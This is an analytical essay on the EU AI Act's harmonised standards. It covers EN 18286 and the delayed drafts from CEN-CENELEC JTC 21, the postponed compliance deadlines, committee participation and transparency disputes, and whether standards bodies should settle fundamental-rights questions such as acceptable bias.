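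ETUC reported in November that some experts in the working groups had raised concerns, and that the committee's chair had written an implementation plan to take them into account. Concern was understandable, because members who had spent years writing these six drafts would now receive them for information and final comments. Skipping the formal vote also meant that a company could be following a standard with known faults that the committee had put off correcting.

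CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and every draft would still go to a full public enquiry. This partly answers the objection, because national bodies could still reject a bad draft. But a country that wanted one important change would have to vote against the whole draft or risk waiting for the next version. The process has since also drawn criticism from outside the committee, including the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

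### EN 18286, the first standard with legal effect

The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach the enquiry stage. Its working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran from the end of that month until 22 January 2026.

The national members then rejected the draft. CEN and CENELEC count votes by the number of national members in favour and by the population they represent, and the draft fell short on both measures, according to ETUC. The members also sent 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to go through requests to reconsider those answers. The group had to be selective, because discussing every comment would have left less than two minutes for each.

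Because of the rejection, the committee couldn't use the new shortcut. If a few more countries had voted in favour, CEN and CENELEC could have published the draft and left all 1,288 comments for the next version. The failed vote therefore probably improved the standard but delayed it by some months.

The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* confirms that the members approved the text that month. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, exactly a year after the working group agreed on its first complete text.

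EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Article 17 lists 13 elements, including procedures for testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records.

EN 18286 doesn't give a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself, including data quality, transparency and robustness. CEN-CENELEC says the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but it does so as part of managing the organisation.

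Article 17 partly addresses this gap by requiring companies to document which standards they apply and, where harmonised standards don't cover a requirement, how they will meet it by other means. Until the remaining standards are published, a company that follows EN 18286 has to set its own method and threshold for robustness and defend them to an inspector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything", which overstates how much it helps anyone who wants to know how well a product works.

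The legal texts also describe the scope of the presumption differently. In its June 2025 request, the European Commission described it as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The July 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for a wider set of requirements and obligations that includes Article 17. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 because the Commission has now cited it, but a court might one day have to decide how much protection the standard gives.

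A company can't substitute ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the quality management system that the Act requires. JTC 21 put the standard to an enquiry in early 2026 so that Europe could adopt it directly, but doesn't intend it to be harmonised under the Act. The Commission's reason is that the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the required system. Much of the paperwork for the two will probably overlap.

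### Where the other drafts stand

The table combines the latest dated information on each subject. Several drafts may have moved on since July 2026.

| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft finished in December 2025, still under development in July 2026 |
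| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Under development in July 2026, with a German draft edition dated November |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | At enquiry from May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Previously prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Working group's text finished by early 2026, current number unclear |
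| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Commission previewed the draft in late 2025, still under development in July 2026 |

The risk management draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and includes methods for deciding whether a company's safeguards reduce those risks to an acceptable level. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists an English edition of the draft from June 2026 and marks it as withdrawn. The project may still be active, because national bodies also withdraw a draft when a newer text replaces it, and Portail Qualité included the project in its July list.

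The dataset draft is one of the more promising for measurement because, according to ETUC, it defines metrics and methods for judging whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Experts worked on it and the bias draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, and both had a June target for submission to the Commission.

Under the July 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A late cybersecurity standard should therefore cause fewer problems than a late robustness standard, because there is no alternative legal route for robustness.

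### Where robustness went

The catalogues differ on robustness because JTC 21 has rearranged its "trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, more than once. In autumn 2025 the committee approved new scopes for two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. An older data sheet from Portail Qualité shows this arrangement, and ETUC still used it in February 2026, when the text on accuracy and robustness was about to go to the Commission.

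By July, the committee had split the old part 1 into three parts. Logging kept the number prEN 18229-1, transparency became prEN 18229-2, and human oversight became prEN 18229-3. "prEN 18229-2" therefore referred to the robustness draft in February and the transparency draft in July. A company that finds this number in a contract or a consultant's slides would need to check the title and date to tell which draft is meant.

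None of the European drafts in the July list from Portail Qualité has robustness in its title. The committee probably hasn't dropped the subject, since the Commission explicitly asked for it and the working group had finished a draft. The data sheet names only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so the draft may well continue under a project number missing from the sheet.

Some of the detail on accuracy and robustness will come from other documents. JTC 21 is following the draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029, which covers statistical tests of robustness, and is writing its own standard on evaluating computer vision, prEN 18281. It is also working with SC 42 on ISO/IEC 23282, a standard on evaluating language-processing systems that includes requirements for how testers apply its metrics. These documents are closer to test methods than anything in EN 18286, though a test method for language systems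 doesn't determine what error rate is "appropriate" for a hiring tool.

### New deadlines for companies

The AI Act's duties for hiring software were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the Commission cited its first standard. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, postponed those duties.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
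| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In its recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, the European Union blamed the postponement on delays in standards, common specifications and guidance, and on the slow appointment of national authorities. Finishing the standards on time might therefore not have been enough to keep the original date.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. I think this was the better choice, because companies can plan around a fixed date and a slow committee can't delay people's legal protection. Fixed dates also remove an incentive to stall, since some of the companies that would benefit from a delay have experts on the committee.

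Companies may have little time to use the standards before the duties begin. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long with the logging standard, planned for 30 May 2027, the citation will come at the start of September, three months before the duties begin. The draft bias standard could leave even less time. If its enquiry opened in November 2026 and the remaining steps took as long as they did for EN 18286, the Commission would cite it only weeks before that date. A successful first vote could save several months, but disagreement about what counts as unfair could cancel out that saving.

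Postponement also lets more systems avoid the new duties. A system already on the market before the duties apply to it must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the robustness requirement. The exemption should matter less for software that developers redesign often, but it gives them a reason to describe large changes as small ones.

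The amendments also added to the standards bodies' workload. The Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. A maker of AI medical devices could then run one set of tests and keep one set of documents for both. But these joint standards have to build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which don't exist yet.

### Why the standards are late

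The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, but its first request allowed less than two. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the request to its citation, which was faster than average but missed the deadline by almost a year and a half. The average covers many kinds of standard and may count from a different starting point, but the difference between six years and two is large enough to suggest that the Commission set a deadline the standards system was unlikely to meet.

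Time pressure affects standards outside AI too. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, describes time pressure on harmonised standards and ever-shorter innovation cycles as problems already visible before the AI work ran late. The normal procedure is slow even when nobody disagrees, and the Commission's reviews make it longer.

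The late legal text clearly delayed the work too. The committee had no final Act for the first year and no request that matched it for the first two. But this explains less of the delay with each month, because the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems have been settled since June 2024. The quality management group took 16 months from then to agree on a full draft, and the bias group was still circulating a working draft after 21 months.

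EN 18286 may have finished well before the other drafts because its subject was less novel. Standards bodies have written management-system standards for decades, and EN 18286 could draw on familiar models for quality management. Nobody had a comparable model for a bias standard that works for hiring, credit and medical software. The procedure and the late law can't explain the difference, because all the drafts faced both.

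Covering fundamental rights makes this harder. A committee on product safety can discuss how many injuries a machine causes and what a guard would cost, but what level of discrimination is "acceptable" is a question about values. A management standard can avoid the question by requiring the company to have a procedure for it. A risk management standard has to specify more about what the procedure should achieve, and a bias standard has to specify still more.

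The Commission wanted standards that apply across sectors, which makes these difficulties worse because each sentence has to make sense for both a school's admissions software and a hospital scanner. The decision to freeze unrelated projects in September 2025 suggests that the boards thought the committee was overloaded.

Open disputes seem to explain less of the delay. The failed vote is the most visible one, but only 20 weeks passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote, and the committee would have needed part of that time to prepare the text anyway. Arguments inside working groups may have taken much more time, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of novelty, because people argue longest about questions that nobody has answered before.

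The order in which the drafts advanced fits this account fairly well, since the quality management standard finished first and the standards that would measure a system's properties are behind it. The quality management text was agreed in October 2025 and the risk management text in December. The texts on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness followed early in 2026, and those on bias and datasets came last.

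The pattern has exceptions. The accuracy and robustness draft kept pace with the one on logging, which mostly involves recording events. The cybersecurity group had a draft ready for preview in November 2025, before most of the others, but it was still unfinished eight months later. With so few documents, the number of capable volunteers in each group could also have made a large difference.

### The October 2026 proposal

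On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on European standards to replace the one from 2012. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes the main measures for speeding up the work. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, and the law would clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. Companies could use interim documents to support a claim of conformity before the full standard is finished. The Commission could make more use of specifications from outside the official European system, and other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work.

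The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a new Expert Centre on European Standardisation would provide "strategic steering". The Commission expects the proposed measures to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Four years from the first request for AI standards would be May 2027, two years after the original deadline but about seven months before the new one.

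The interim documents could help AI companies most. A provider could start building its logs to follow a nearly finished draft and get some legal credit for doing so, instead of guessing what the final text will require. But the requirements could change afterwards. EN 18286 attracted 1,288 comments after its drafters had agreed on it unanimously, so a company that had followed the first version might have had to redo some of its work.

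Opening the system to other organisations addresses novelty more directly than a deadline does. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, and describes the current system as poorly adapted to fast-moving fields such as software. A group that already runs AI tests could write a detailed method faster than a committee starting from nothing. But a faster procedure doesn't settle how much bias is acceptable, and including more organisations could increase disagreement about it.

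Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. They took less than eight months to pass the AI Act amendments, with a deadline only weeks away. At that speed they would pass the new law around the end of May 2027, six months before the duties for hiring software begin. A complete overhaul of the standards system will probably take longer, so JTC 21 will have to finish most of its AI standards under the existing rules.

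## Who takes part in writing standards and who can read them

The public can't look up who is writing the European AI standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The most detailed public count is in *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU. The report identified 143 members.

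| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most of the European firms had one person on the committee, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

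The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people whose involvement others had described in posts and a few they found through conference biographies. They couldn't confirm every claim, and they missed members who don't advertise their role. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 experts missed by the search were. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee that civil servants mostly lack, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who lists their membership.

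The European Commission has given two different accounts of the balance of participants. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry made up the majority. A year later, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, the share from outside industry would rise from 45% to 62%. Consultants don't have to name their clients publicly, so it's hard to know which description is more accurate.

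### Votes, fees and time

Individual experts debate the text in working groups, but national standards bodies vote on the finished draft. Each body first agrees a position in its own mirror committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

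A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had expressed very similar views, which looked like consensus, but they all had the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly head the German, British and Irish delegations. These employees have to present the position their national committee agreed, but they can also influence what the committee agrees.

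Participants usually pay a membership fee to their national body and cover their own travel. The time required is probably a greater burden than the money. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes collecting feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. An official on one national committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards, so the number of members is a poor guide to who drafts the text.

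The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise struggle to take part in writing standards. The European Commission reports these average annual payments, which cover standards on all subjects, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
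| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

None of the four has a vote, but they do have some influence, since the small-business association leads the group responsible for EN 18286. Their places in JTC 21 don't automatically give them places in SC 42, where much of the source material originates. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that working at both levels would require twice the resources. Delegations from poorer countries to SC 42 are also small.

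### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. She also challenged its earlier statement that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In a 2016 case, *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice had held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

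In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and reviewing the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Their checklist covers whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. On a strict reading, a clause that lets each company choose its own limit could fail the second criterion.

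The Commission declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it is not a reason to withhold the names of experts' employers. When asked to publish those names, the Commission said that it didn't hold the information and that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. That concern makes more sense for documents the two bodies might sell than for a list of employers.

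Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wasn't satisfied on transparency. In April 2026 she requested a meeting in a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness while a standard is still being written.

European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. Anjinho also credited the Commission with working to increase civil society's participation, but encouraged it to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent.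 She made a series of suggestions for doing so, but they aren't binding. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her mandate, so any change depends on how strongly the Commission presses the standards bodies.

### Who can read the texts

Standards bodies have traditionally sold their texts, including those that help companies comply with EU law. In 2018, the non-profit groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards that support EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because the standards bodies held the copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

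On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court reasoned that cited standards form part of EU law because the presumption of conformity gives them legal effects. People need to be able to find out what the law is, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

The Court didn't abolish copyright in standards, as CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) noted the same day. Getting a copy from the Commission therefore doesn't automatically give someone the right to republish it. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money* interprets the judgment as requiring free access to harmonised standards once they are part of EU law.

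The Commission now accepts a duty to disclose harmonised standards, but only after it cites them in the Official Journal.

| Text | Does the 2024 judgment require access? |
|---|---|
| EN 18286 on quality management | Yes, since its citation on 14 October 2026 |
| Drafts such as prEN 18283 on bias | Not in the Commission's view, though anyone can comment through a national body during the enquiry |
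| Minutes and lists of participants | Not in the Commission's view, and the Court took no position |
| ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems | No, because it isn't a harmonised standard |

Disclosure will be a harder question when a cited standard depends on one that isn't cited. The draft on logging, for example, relies on ISO/IEC 24970, so a reader with only the European text would have only part of the requirements. The Court's reasoning seems to favour disclosing both, but ISO and IEC have an obvious interest in resisting this. In late 2024, they sued the Commission in the General Court over its release of harmonised standards containing their material.

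Standards bodies can offer their texts for free instead of selling them. In 2023, IEEE began offering several of its AI ethics standards free of charge, including IEEE 7001 on transparency.

### Whether private committees should settle questions of rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) made an early version of this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They expected standards bodies to do much of the real rule-making, though these bodies had little experience of fundamental rights and the European Parliament had no veto over them.

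1. Harmonised standards for the AI Act will settle questions about fundamental rights, such as how much bias is acceptable.
2. Most companies will treat these standards as if they were the law.
3. Whoever settles such questions should be accountable to the people affected.
4. The committees that write the standards are not accountable enough.

If all four are true, the committees shouldn't settle these questions.

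Premise 1 describes a real change in what standards are for. Gornet and Maxwell, in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that the EU's system assumes politicians make the political decisions and standards bodies make "purely technical" ones. How much bias is acceptable is partly a political question. But the documents published so far mostly leave the limit to the provider, so the committee may not settle it. That is unlikely to reassure Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, because a company selling a hiring tool is less accountable to applicants than a committee is.

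Standards are legally voluntary, which is the usual reply to Premise 2, but most companies will probably follow them anyway because the alternatives can be expensive. The European Ombudsman noted that following harmonised standards can be the only practical way to show compliance with EU product safety law.

Premise 3 is plausible but needs some qualification. Engineers on standards committees have long made decisions that affect how many people are injured by machines, such as how high a guard rail should be, and few people think Parliament should vote on each one. Fairness is different because the choice of metric can move errors from one group of people to another, whereas a guard rail rarely makes one worker safer by putting another in danger.

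Defenders of the system mostly dispute Premise 4. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, national governments and Parliament can object, and consumer and labour groups have funded places. These safeguards are real but limited. The Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets its legal objectives. If one draft allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between groups and another allowed 10, both might fit the Act's general wording, and officials reviewing them would have no clear reason to prefer either. Governments and Parliament can formally object after citation, but the Commission decides the outcome. The funded groups can speak but can't vote, and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) argues that the system still doesn't give civil society enough of a say.

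The best defence of leaving these standards to expert committees is that public authorities don't have enough technical staff to write them. About a dozen officials reviewed drafts from a committee of more than 200 experts, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed using common specifications for rights that standards don't cover, and creating a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids. Either would require the EU to hire many more specialists or borrow them from companies.

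This defence is more convincing for test methods than for limits. Designing a reliable test of hiring software takes specialists, but whoever decides how large a gap to tolerate mainly needs authority. A committee could write the test and list the value judgements it had left open, and Parliament or the Commission could then decide them in public. The procedure currently has no such step, and the emergency measures of October 2025 instead removed a vote.

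### What wider participation changes

There is little direct evidence on whether a broader committee writes a different standard. The most relevant AI case is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Others objected that it didn't fit the Act, and the committee eventually agreed to go through it line by line and keep what fitted. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, according to the group's report.

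On this account, the objectors changed the standard and the argument delayed it. But the account comes from interviews for a report critical of the companies, and some interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay. The Commission also found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable in its own assessment, so it would probably have refused to cite the standard whoever had taken part in drafting it.

The same expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. This could show the value of having different people on the committee, or just of having a law to compare the text with.

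Outside AI, ISO 26000, a 2010 guide to social responsibility, is the best-known attempt at broad participation in writing a standard. ISO's consumer policy committee proposed work on the subject, and ISO gave separate places in the drafting group to consumers, labour, industry, government, non-governmental organisations, and a sixth category of researchers and others. About 450 experts from 99 countries took part. An agreement with the International Labour Organization required the text to be consistent with international labour standards, so labour interests had a documented effect on the content. The work took more than five years. The result contains only guidance because ISO had ruled out a certifiable standard before the group first met, not because participation was broad.

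JTC 21 already has much of the material for a better study in the 1,288 comments on EN 18286 and the editor's answers. If CEN and CENELEC published these with the type of organisation that submitted each comment, researchers could count how often the committee accepted changes from consumer groups, unions and companies, and how long each dispute took to resolve.
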